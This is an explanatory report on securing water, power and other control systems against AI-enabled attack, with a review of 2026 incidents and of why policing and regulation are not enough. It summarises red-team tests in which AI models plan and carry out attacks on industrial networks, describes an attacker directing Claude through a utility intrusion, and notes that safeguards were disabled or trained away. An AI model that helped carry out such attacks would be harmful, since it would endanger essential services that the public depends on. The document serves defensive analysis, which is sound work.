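# Securing critical computing systems against AI-enabled attack by means other than regulation

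## Critical computing systems and protections that do not depend on law

Critical computing systems are the computers and networks behind electricity, drinking water, fuel, hospitals and telecommunications. These are essential services, meaning that losing one soon endangers life or halts an economy. Some of the machines are information technology (IT), the ordinary office computers that handle billing, email and payroll. Others are operational technology (OT), which monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. An intruder in a water utility's billing system can steal or lock up records, while one who reaches the OT may be able to shut off the water supply.

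Operational technology (OT) used to be hard to attack from a distance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that early control systems were separate from other networks and ran on specialised hardware. Operators have since adopted standard computers and network links, which save money and travel but also let outsiders reach the systems. AI models now let people with little training plan and write attacks. Governments can respond with legal mandates and the police with arrests, but many protections need neither. They are easier to understand with some knowledge of how a control system works.

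### From the operator's screen to the pump

Suppose evening demand has drawn down a town's storage tank, and an operator at the treatment plant wants a distant pump to refill it. The operator's screen, or human-machine interface, shows the tanks, pumps and valves with live readings. The operator raises the tank's target level, or set point, from 60 to 80 per cent full. The interface sends the new set point to a control server, the central machine of a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers readings from scattered sites and sends instructions back. The server forwards the set point to the pumping station by radio, telephone line, cable, satellite or the internet.

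A programmable logic controller (PLC) at the station receives the new set point. A PLC is a small industrial computer that directly runs pumps, valves, breakers or motors. This PLC reads the level sensor, compares the reading with the set point and switches on the pump motor because the water is too low. When the water reaches the new level, the PLC stops the pump. Akoto (2026) compares the device to a household thermostat in *Iranian hackers and America's Achilles heel on water*. Meanwhile, the control server requests readings from the station at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), and the operator watches the tank fill.

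The PLC does the moment-to-moment work by itself. If the link to the plant fails, it can often hold the last set point it received, so an operator can, in principle, disconnect control systems from other networks and keep the service running. But the operator knows only what the PLC and the server report. An intruder who falsifies the readings can hide a change to the equipment or lead the operator to make a harmful one. The plant's engineering workstation holds the tools for rewriting the PLC's program, so whoever controls the workstation can change how the PLC responds to every set point. Some PLCs have a physical key switch to guard against this, and NIST advises operators to leave it in the "Run" position except when programming the device.

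Other people and machines can join this path. Managers want production figures, so the office network often has a link to the control server. In one of NIST's example layouts, the corporate network can reach every control centre. If the office and plant share login accounts, an intruder who steals a password in the office can use it in the plant. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, describes this route.

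Attackers can also enter a utility's network through its vendors. The firm that supplied the controls often keeps a remote connection to diagnose faults without a site visit, so the utility depends on the vendor's security as well as its own. CISA lists tampered vendor updates and unrestricted vendor logins among the ways attackers have entered networks.

Some PLCs also sit directly on the internet, with no firewall in front of them. Remote connections are useful because, as Akoto points out, a water system can span many square miles, and they let a small staff watch a distant tank or receive an alarm after hours. But anyone who scans the internet can find the same PLC. In Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026), the security firm Tenable traces repeated break-ins at small utilities to PLCs exposed in this way and to consumer remote-access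 tools on control networks. Utilities also do not always know where their connections are. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies from six other countries, warns that an unsecured radio link may appear on no network diagram and still form part of the network's edge.

### Why the equipment is hard to protect

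Much of the difficulty comes from the age of the equipment. An office computer lasts three to five years, while NIST puts the life of OT components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, and CISA describes it in decades. Old devices may lack the memory or processing power for encryption, logs, or even passwords, so a utility cannot simply add these protections. Manufacturers also eventually stop issuing security updates. NCSC advises operators to treat such products as untrusted and separate them from the rest of the network, but only as a temporary measure while they set a timetable for replacement.

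Where a fix does exist, installing it can interrupt the service, because a PLC may not run its pump while it restarts. Operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, and both they and the vendor need to test the update first. CISA cautions that even an ordinary network scan for flaws may knock an old device offline. According to NIST, some vendors withdraw support from customers who install outside security software without the vendor's approval.

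An operator who leaves a known flaw in place for months may be weighing the certainty of an interruption from patching against the possibility of an attack, rather than being careless. CISA discourages patching outside scheduled maintenance unless the danger is unusually large. Waiting was easier to defend when few people had the skill to exploit the flaw.

Many control devices accept a command without authentication, which is a check of who sent it. A related integrity check shows whether anyone altered the message on the way. According to CISA, "Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption." An intruder who gets onto such a network may need no further password to command a pump. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes a separate CISA warning that attackers can impersonate a device or modify a message in transit.

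Secure versions of the industrial protocols (the formats in which devices exchange messages) have existed for more than two decades, but few owners and operators use them. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) reports that CISA interviewed them to learn why. One reason is that customers with newer equipment often switch off its secure features so that it will work with older devices. Another is the worry that the security features will themselves stop the plant, for instance when a digital certificate expires. CISA therefore prioritizes signing messages over encrypting them. A signature proves the origin of a message but leaves the content readable, so operations can continue if a certificate lapses. This priority makes sense for a water plant, where preventing outsiders from changing the tank level matters much more than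 preventing them from reading it.

All of this work falls on very few people. A small utility may have one IT employee, or none. The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems. *Cybersecurity a top priority for utilities, report finds* (2025), a survey by the American Water Works Association (AWWA), found that a quarter of the small systems reported limited ability to implement security controls. The true share may well be higher, because understaffed utilities may be less likely to answer surveys. Juneau, Alaska, manages its water production with three people. Its control network had grown piecemeal until roughly 50 remote nodes were communicating in undocumented ways, and only two or three veteran operators knew how it worked, according to WaterISAC's *How a Three-Person Team Closed OT Visibility Gaps at Juneau’s Water Utility* (2026). Some utilities hire outside help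 instead. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) describes one that contracted a security firm because it lacked the resources for a full-time employee.

### Attackers, AI models and the scale of harm

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to gain access or control, but attackers do not always need one. An unchanged factory password is a mistake in how the utility set up the device, and a software patch may not fix it. A protocol without authentication works as its designers intended, so the remedy is to replace it or put a protective layer around it. Such weaknesses limit how much better flaw-finding can achieve, however good AI becomes at it.

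An AI-enabled actor is a person or group that uses AI models to plan, write or carry out an attack. The term covers intelligence services, criminal gangs and amateurs. Amateurs have the most to gain, because the others could already hire experts.

The kind of model the actor uses also matters. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it themselves. Nobody can withdraw access to downloaded copies, and a user with some skill can train away the refusals the developer built in.

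Mass harm here means death, injury or loss of an essential service on the scale of a city or more. The July 2026 attacks on more than thirty Minnesota water utilities fell short of this high threshold because staff ran equipment by hand and the water stayed safe to drink. But an attacker can cut off several of a city's services without attacking each one. NIST describes a scenario in which a microwave link fails in a power company's control network. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a regional blackout. Water treatment and fuel pipelines in the region then lose electricity.

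### Where regulation begins

A non-regulatory measure is a protection that works without a legal duty backed by penalties. One test is whether the protection would still be put in place if no authority could fine, prosecute or close down an operator for leaving it out.

In the United States, federal rules require some protective measures and leave others to the operator. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the main rules. Mandatory standards apply to the bulk electric system but not to local distribution. A water system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks and review the assessment every five years, but the law sets no standard for how good the resulting protection must be. The assessment is therefore required, but a utility that then puts a firewall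 in front of its programmable logic controllers (PLCs) does so by choice, at least under these federal rules.

Government guidance is voluntary as long as nobody enforces it. NCSC describes its connectivity principles as "goals rather than minimum requirements". The same advice becomes regulation once an inspector can demand it, and it can become voluntary again. In 2023 the EPA announced that inspections of water systems must cover cybersecurity, but it later rescinded the requirement, as the engineering company Black & Veatch (2024) recounts. A utility could have run the same checks throughout, whether or not they were required.

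Subsidies are slightly harder to classify because the money comes from compulsory taxes and usually carries conditions. But a utility that dislikes the conditions can decline the grant, so only the taxpayer is compelled. A subsidy for new controllers or shared security staff is therefore non-regulatory. That label becomes misleading if a utility cannot operate without the money, because it then has about as little choice as it would under a mandate.

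Insurance works in much the same way. Some insurers refuse to cover an organisation unless it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. An operator that refuses loses its cover but keeps its right to operate, so the condition is non-regulatory. It would become regulatory if a statute required operators to carry the insurance, because the insurer would then be indirectly enforcing a public duty. CSIS favours enforceable minimum standards but accepts that insurers may prove effective where regulation meets political resistance. It worries that relying on insurers could create a two-tier system in which only companies that can afford robust cover get the security.

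"Legal duty" in the definition must mean a duty that the state imposes, or it would also cover procurement terms. NCSC encourages buyers to write minimum security requirements into their contracts, including requirements for updates and access control. A buyers' guide available from IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, recommends products that have no default passwords and arrive with old, insecure protocols switched off. A court can enforce such a contract, and a supplier that breaks it may owe damages, but its terms are non-regulatory because the supplier accepted them in exchange for payment. A statute that compelled every public utility to insert the terms would regulate the utilities, while a vendor would still be free not to sell to them.

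An AI company's own release policy, such as holding a model back or giving it first to the defenders of essential services, also counts as non-regulatory if the company can reverse it without penalty. It becomes regulatory once a law requires the policy and punishes departures from it. Either way, it is an awkward protection for a water utility, which has no say in the policy and cannot count on it lasting. The policy also binds only one company. If a rival publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, the first company's restraint will have given defenders only a head start, meaning the time between their first use of an AI capability and attackers' access to the same capability.

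Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, gave protections of this kind an unusually large role. They wrote for the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit in California, and for a colloquium on catastrophic and existential risk at the University of California, Los Angeles. They wanted to widen the choice of ways to reduce the dangers of advanced nanotechnology and of AI beyond human level, while avoiding centralised solutions. They considered secure computing a precondition for the rest, because a system that watches for dangerous technology or holds AIs to agreed rules runs on computers, and it fails if an attacker can take them over. They also discussed the limits of surveillance, software with mathematical proofs of security, and industry's reluctance to adopt such software. They feared that an attack on the US electric grid could leave a multi-state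 region without power for months, and called "capability-based upgrades to grid software" by far the most urgent of their recommendations. In a capability-based design, each program can use only the files, devices and powers that another part of the system has expressly given it. They based this urgency on warnings from 2014 and 2015, including an estimate from the insurance market Lloyd's of up to $1 trillion in damage. They did not explain how a utility would fit such a design to controllers too old to support a password.

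## What a small group needs to cause mass harm quickly, and what AI changes

As the Minnesota attacks of July 2026 showed, disturbing the controls of many towns at once need not cause mass harm. A small group that wants to cause it has to do much more than break in, and it has to act before the utilities or the police can respond. Five conditions must all hold:

- a capable tool: software, and the knowledge to use it, that can take control of the target's particular equipment
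- a way in: a path from the attacker's computer to that equipment, such as a PLC on the internet or a stolen vendor password
- reach across many sites: control of enough of them at about the same time, or of one that serves a whole city
- a physical effect: commands that stop the service or damage equipment, beyond locking office files or blanking a screen
- damage that outlasts repair: an outage longer than stored water, backup generators and manual work can cover

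Each protection removes one of these conditions. Taking a PLC off the internet removes one way for attackers to get in. A tank that holds two days of water gives the repair crew that long to restore supply before customers run out.

Even if AI makes only some of the conditions easier to meet, it can make an attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt has a one in ten chance of meeting each condition, given that it has met the ones before. The chance of meeting all five is one in 100,000. If AI guaranteed the tool and the way in but changed nothing else, the chance would rise to one in 1,000. AI also makes attempts cheaper, and a thousand attempts at those odds would produce one success on average. In practice, the conditions also depend on one another. If many utilities have left the same factory password on the same model of PLC, an attacker who gets into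 one can probably get into the rest, which is an example of a common-mode failure.

AI has made the five requirements easier to meet, but unevenly. Capable tools have become far easier to make, and the strongest models can now get through a well-defended office network. The evidence that AI extends an attacker's reach is newer and more limited. There is almost no evidence so far that AI has helped anyone cause a physical effect or lasting damage.

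### A capable tool

Attacking a programmable logic controller (PLC) used to require knowledge of that specific device. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Markus Mueller of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks, who says attackers might once have had to obtain the device or study its manuals. AI can now do much of that study for them.

The clearest public case appears in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, an August 2026 warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the EPA. Attackers used AI and public information to write tools for a family of Siemens controllers, and disguised the tools as ordinary monitoring software. The tools could read and change a controller's data and program. They relied on known flaws, weak passwords and controllers that anyone could find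 from the internet. The agencies reported no damage, but judged that the attackers were testing the tools and studying their targets, probably to prepare for later disruption.

Laboratory tests give a better idea of how much skill the model now provides. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten models information about simulated industrial systems and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that three succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model managed 36.2 per cent and the best American one 5.2 per cent. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the study included 16,980 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan, 13,884 were single decisions and 576 were simulated runs.

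An attacker with a plan would still have much to do. Frenos gave the models information that a real attacker would first have to find, and the models sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos acknowledges that the study does not show AI choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. It is also puzzling that three models the researchers counted among the most capable succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent of attempts. Because Frenos did not name the models, outsiders cannot tell whether these three could not do the task or refused it.

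The scores may also be too low, since Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models. When the US consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models on their ability to break into a computer network, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, against 80 for the leader, Claude Mythos. Booz Allen found that inexpensive supporting software was enough to upset this order, as The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* recounts. A low score for a model on its own is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could do little with it.

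Booz Allen has also tested models on real industrial equipment. In an isolated laboratory in Virginia, it built a stand-in for a factory, with hundreds of office and OT devices, working controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models were given only the network's boundaries, with no documents or guidance. They met all eight goals, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. One run went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found, took control of and moved the robotic arm. The rules required the models to wait for human approval before anything physical happened, so the test measured how well they could attack under supervision.

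The models mostly used factory passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done, but in one run they did work that would have taken several specialists days. That is alarming for a plant with ordinary weaknesses. It is weaker evidence of what the models could do at a plant that had fixed those weaknesses.

Both Frenos and Booz Allen sell security services, so they gain when operators worry. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the company's Virginia laboratory to clients. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*, the company released its ranking of models as it announced an addition to its security products and claimed that its countermeasures cut the success of AI attackers by more than 95 per cent. These commercial interests are a reason to want the tests repeated independently, though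 they do not make the results wrong.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had found a similar time saving with a much older model, which Anthropic, its developer, identifies as Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic says that in summer 2025 the laboratory gave Claude some ready-made tools and had it reconstruct attacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic, the laboratory estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks.

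Models have since also become better at finding flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy tasks and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any tasks in the most difficult class.

So far, however, attackers have mainly used AI to do familiar things faster. CISA has responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI to automate stages of their work. On 30 November 2026 it told organisations that these tools change neither the attackers' techniques nor the vulnerabilities they target, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The security company Sophos takes nearly the same view in *AI Security 2026*, which describes evidence of entirely new types of attack as "limited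 rather than absent".

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned and found attackers using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. All 13,873 malicious actions fitted a category in an existing public catalogue of attack techniques. This doesn't rule out new attacks, because the categories are broad and an attack on a newly found flaw could still fit one. Anthropic thinks the catalogue misses the most dangerous change, which is that AI can link the stages of an attack and choose the next step without human direction.

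A lack of new techniques is only mildly comforting for water utilities, because old techniques work against a controller that cannot check who sent a command.

### A way in

An attacker with a good tool still needs a path to the equipment, and one who broke into a large water utility did not find one. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area, and stole large amounts of data. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the utility intrusion from more than 350 files, most of them AI-written attack scripts. Dragos, an industrial security company, worked with the researchers at Gambit Security who had recovered the files.

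The attacker entered the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that linked the office systems to the control equipment and rated it a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment and little knowledge of it. Claude then read the vendor's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker breached the control systems.

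Up to that point, AI had done much of the technical work. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program of attack tools and revised it as parts failed, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data. Dragos estimates that this reduced days or weeks of development to hours. The server required only one password, so the outcome might have been different if the utility had kept the factory password.

Dragos sells monitoring for OT networks, so its advice that operators need monitoring as well as prevention suits its business. But it also plays down the more alarming claims about AI, which makes its account easier to trust. When it published its findings in May 2026, it had seen no attacker use AI agents to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and it judged that current models offered no new abilities specific to control systems.

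Models have since become much better at moving through office networks. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no planted route for the models to find. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without instructions on how to do it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

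AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and devised techniques for the obstacles they met, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. The familiar techniques that CISA and Sophos observed may therefore be a better guide to what attackers have needed so far than to what the best models can do.

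Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists many caveats from AISI. AISI had disabled the safeguards that make the public versions of the models refuse such work. Automated protection ran on the machines, but there were no human or AI defenders to notice and respond to the intrusion. One set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, without cloud services or real users. A setup error let the models start closer to the protected systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details.

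Zero Energy was an office-type network, so it is relevant to the stage the Monterrey attacker had reached, when an intruder is searching the office network for a route to the plant. It did not directly test whether a model can operate a pump. AISI studied control systems separately in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing the models could use brought roughly the same further progress. The researchers saw no levelling off, so an attacker may be able to make up for a weaker model by spending more on computing.

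Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes a warning from Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer at the NCSC, that the Zero Energy result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could get into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

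On 24 November the NCSC had published a more reassuring finding. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The two findings are compatible because they concern different models. Attackers that autumn were pairing automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access. AISI tested some of the strongest closed models with their safeguards off, and few attackers can obtain those while developers' restrictions hold.

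That difference may not last long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Haigh, who uses a figure of four to six months, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, but AISI cautions that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. The "nearly all" finding is a strong reason to adopt ordinary precautions now, though it is a poor forecast for a utility whose controllers have to last into the 2030s.

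### Reach across many sites

The Monterrey utility serves a whole metropolitan area, so an attacker who took over its controls would not need a second target. Where many small utilities share a region, the attacker has to repeat the intrusion many times, which software does well. Inside a plant, one connection can also lead to many machines. In the Booz Allen test, a model found a gateway with open connections to fourteen OT devices, including every programmable controller it had identified.

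An attack in October 2026 shows the scale that automation can reach in office systems. Attackers compromised the software supplier ConnectWise and then tried to log in to the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 customer organisations. The FBI, quoted in The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026), linked the attack to an AI-powered tool that can go from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI's count covers every organisation targeted, whether or not the logins succeeded.

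CISA likewise finds that attackers with automated AI tools target more organisations and try a wider variety of routes, although it has not said how many incidents it has handled. On 5 December the FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. It named neither the victims nor the culprits, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI aimed its advice particularly at operators of online applications and cloud services, which suggests that office systems were the main target.

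The widest known campaign against control equipment may not have depended on AI. On 30 July 2026 the FBI and EPA warned that attackers had caused US water and wastewater utilities to lose monitoring and control of their PLCs. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reports that the attacks disrupted facilities in at least seven states, with effects that included pressure loss and flooding. The controllers were made by Rockwell Automation, and this warning is separate from the August one about AI-written tools for Siemens equipment. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed the water attacks to AI.

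News reports in early August gave a larger number of states because they used a broader measure. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reports possible intrusions in at least a dozen states, and CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* also relies on unnamed sources for the figure. A possible intrusion may not have disrupted anything, so the twelve states could include the agencies' seven.

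Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces a later CSIS count of attacks based on public coverage, which includes 36 in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in Alabama. The real total may be higher. A state official quoted in OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) was concerned that the attacks had also affected transport and energy. It is fairly safe to say that there was disruption in at least seven states and that intrusions were suspected in at least twelve.

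The attacks in those five states total 51, or about one for every 3,000 public water systems in the country. The attackers reached many places at once, but only a tiny share of those they might have reached. Better automation could raise that share wherever the same controller is connected to the internet with the same weakness.

Who carried out the attacks is a separate question from whether AI played a part. CyberAv3ngers, a group believed to have links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed responsibility. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* identifies Iran as the likely culprit because the attacks resemble its earlier operations, but notes that Iranian groups often exaggerate their successes. The US government had not officially named anyone by 12 August, and investigators had considered whether the attackers were disguising their identity.

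### A physical effect

Few cyberattacks have physical consequences. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Waterfall Security Solutions counted 57 worldwide in 2025. Waterfall sells protection against such attacks, so it has little reason to undercount them, though operators may not have disclosed them all.

In 2026 an attack shut down a small British power plant for four days. Help Net Security describes it as a gas-turbine plant, but Mueller said in late August that neither the type of plant nor the devices involved were public. The UK government said the incident posed no risk to the wider energy system, according to a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. Press reports blamed hackers linked to Iran, and Mueller had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the US water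 incidents. Here too, nobody has publicly attributed the attack to AI.

None of the year's main incidents shows AI being used to take an attack all the way to physical disruption. Investigators found that AI was used in Monterrey and in the tools for Siemens controllers, but they reported no physical effect in either case. The incidents at the American water utilities and the British plant did have physical effects, but nobody has publicly reported that AI was involved. This may partly be because it is hard to tell afterwards whether a person or a model wrote a command.

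Booz Allen's test partly shows why the last stage is difficult. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and on another run a setting on the equipment blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. But the models often found another method, and they eventually moved the robotic arm. To cause harm at a real plant, an attacker must also understand what a valve or pump does in the wider process and which safety devices will react.

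Attackers are now collecting that knowledge. Dragos has found several groups mapping control loops, the chains of sensor, controller and machine that keep a process steady, and learning how to disrupt them. Dragos believes this removes the last practical barrier between access and physical consequences. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, worries that anyone with a motive can use AI to process public technical drawings and process manuals. AI could plausibly loosen the condition in this way, but the evidence is mostly from preparation and laboratory work.

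Motive also helps to explain why physical attacks are rare. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argues that organised criminals want money and that hurting people is bad for their business. States may hold back because the victim could retaliate. Alex Orleans of the email security company Sublime Security told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Iran generally seems to seek psychological effects more than destruction. None of these restraints applies to a small group that wants mass harm. Such groups have mostly lacked the skill for physical attacks until now, so the small number of past attacks is weak evidence of what they would do if they had it.

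### Damage that outlasts repair

The attacks of 2026 ended well before they could do harm on the scale of a city. CBS News reports that a utility in Georgia restored its water pressure within hours. Officials in some towns told people to boil their water as a precaution. The British plant was out for longer, but other generators could replace its output.

Laboratory tests provide little evidence about this condition. Frenos scored plans, Booz Allen's models had to reach set goals, and a Zero Energy run was complete once the model gained administrative control. None of these results measures how long people would have gone without a service.

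The length of an outage depends first on whether equipment breaks. Staff can reload a controller's program if they have a clean copy, but a ruined pump or generator may need a replacement that nobody has in stock. The five agencies' Siemens warning lists equipment damage and extended downtime among the possible results of an attack. The months-long blackout that Peterson, Miller and Duettmann feared in 2017 would require such damage on a very large scale, and nothing in the incidents of 2026 came close to that.

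AI could, however, prolong an outage without breaking any equipment. If a region has five repair crews and each needs two days to restore a site, restoring thirty sites would take twelve days. An attacker who can reach more sites at once therefore keeps the last of them out of service longer, and one who can easily break in again after each repair can delay recovery further. Manual operation made the Minnesota utilities less dependent on such crews.

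## Why police and regulation cannot do the job alone

Police make an attack riskier for the attacker, and regulators make neglect more expensive for the operator. Both reduce the danger to essential services. The argument that they are not enough has five premises:

1. The threat of punishment stops an attack only if the attacker expects to lose more from it than the attack would bring.
2. Courts punish few hackers, and those most willing to cause mass harm either do not fear punishment or live where no court can reach them.
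3. Punishment comes after the attack, when people may already have suffered harm that nobody can reverse.
4. Lawmakers work more slowly than attackers, and a company can obey every rule and still be easy to attack.
5. Some operators cannot afford to comply, and no country's rules bind everyone whose conduct matters.

If these premises are true, some risk of attack remains however well police and regulators do their work, so the systems themselves have to withstand attacks. Arrests and mandates may still help, and some of the premises are weaker than they first look.

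### When punishment deters

An offender who weighs costs against benefits will hold back if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of punishment, F is what the penalty would cost the offender and G is the gain from the crime. At a 0.3 per cent chance of punishment, a crime that brings in $1 million is deterred only by a penalty worth more than $1 million ÷ 0.003, or about $333 million.

Hardly anyone has that much to lose. Noah Urban, a member of the hacking group Scattered Spider, was sentenced in August 2025 to ten years in prison and ordered to repay $13 million, according to TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*. If Urban valued each year of freedom at $1 million, the whole penalty would have cost him $23 million. With a 0.3 per cent chance of being punished, that penalty would deter only crimes worth less than about $69,000.

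The 0.3 per cent comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, a paper by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the US think tank Third Way. They divided a year's arrests by the number of complaints the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2016. State and local police reported 581 arrests for hacking, and the Secret Service reported 251 for cybercrime. The FBI no longer published a separate count, so they assumed it had made about as many arrests as in earlier years. The total was 871 to 927 arrests against 298,728 complaints. Victims report only about one cybercrime in six, so Eoyang and colleagues think the true rate may be closer to 0.05 per cent.

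The estimate is rough and could be wrong in either direction. Many of the complaints concern online fraud, while most of the arrests are for hacking. Counting only the 193,700 complaints that could credibly be serious breach attempts raises the rate to nearly 0.5 per cent. A single arrest may also account for hundreds of complaints. On the other hand, not every arrest leads to a conviction. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024) counts only 525 people sentenced in federal courts between 2014 and 2021 for offences that involved hacking, or 55 to 81 a year, with no clear trend. TechTarget quotes 2,590 from the same study, but that figure includes people who used cryptocurrency or the dark web, often to sell drugs or obtain child abuse images.

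Probably about 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of ordinary cybercrimes lead to an arrest or charge, but the evidence is weak. The FBI received more than a million complaints in 2025. If arrests had stayed at about 900 a year, the arrest rate would now be below 0.1 per cent of complaints, and if they had grown as fast as complaints, it would still be 0.3 per cent. In England and Wales, about one in 1,000 hacking and fraud cases leads to a charge, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Justice System Failing Cybercrime Victims, Cyber Helpline Finds*. That figure comes from a charity that supports victims, which has an interest in showing that the system fails them. The US National Academies note that national crime statistics cover cybercrime poorly, and two laws passed in 2022 require the FBI to add it as a category.

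The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* shows that ordinary crimes are riskier for the offender. The table applies the formula to each rate. The rates measure slightly different things (arrests in the American rows, charges in the others), so only the large differences mean much.

| Crime | Chance of arrest or charge | Penalty needed to deter a $1 million gain |
|---|---|---|
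| Cybercrime, US, including unreported crime (Eoyang and colleagues) | 0.05% | $2 billion |
| Hacking and fraud, England and Wales (Infosecurity Magazine) | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| Cybercrime reported to the FBI (Eoyang and colleagues) | 0.3% | $333 million |
| Residential burglary, England and Wales (Home Office) | 5.0% | $20 million |
| Robbery, England and Wales (Home Office) | 10.5% | $9.5 million |

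But these averages are a poor guide to an attack on a city, because police do not treat all crimes alike. In England and Wales, 61.5 per cent of the homicides recorded in the year to March 2026 had led to a charge by the time the figures were published. An attack that left a city without water would get at least as much police attention as a homicide. If attackers had a 50 per cent chance of being punished, a penalty equivalent to just over $2 million would outweigh a $1 million gain. The low average is therefore a good reason to doubt that police deter ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could find the people behind a city-wide blackout. The case against relying on police must rest mainly on who would carry out such an attack and when police would catch them.

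### Offenders whom the threat does not reach

Better detective work can raise the chance of punishment to 100 per cent at most. The formula then requires only that the penalty exceed the gain, but for some people it never will. Someone who wants destruction for its own sake, and expects to die or go to prison for it, has already accepted the worst a court can do. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual", meaning those who would act to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. There may be very few of them, but the threat of punishment does not deter them.

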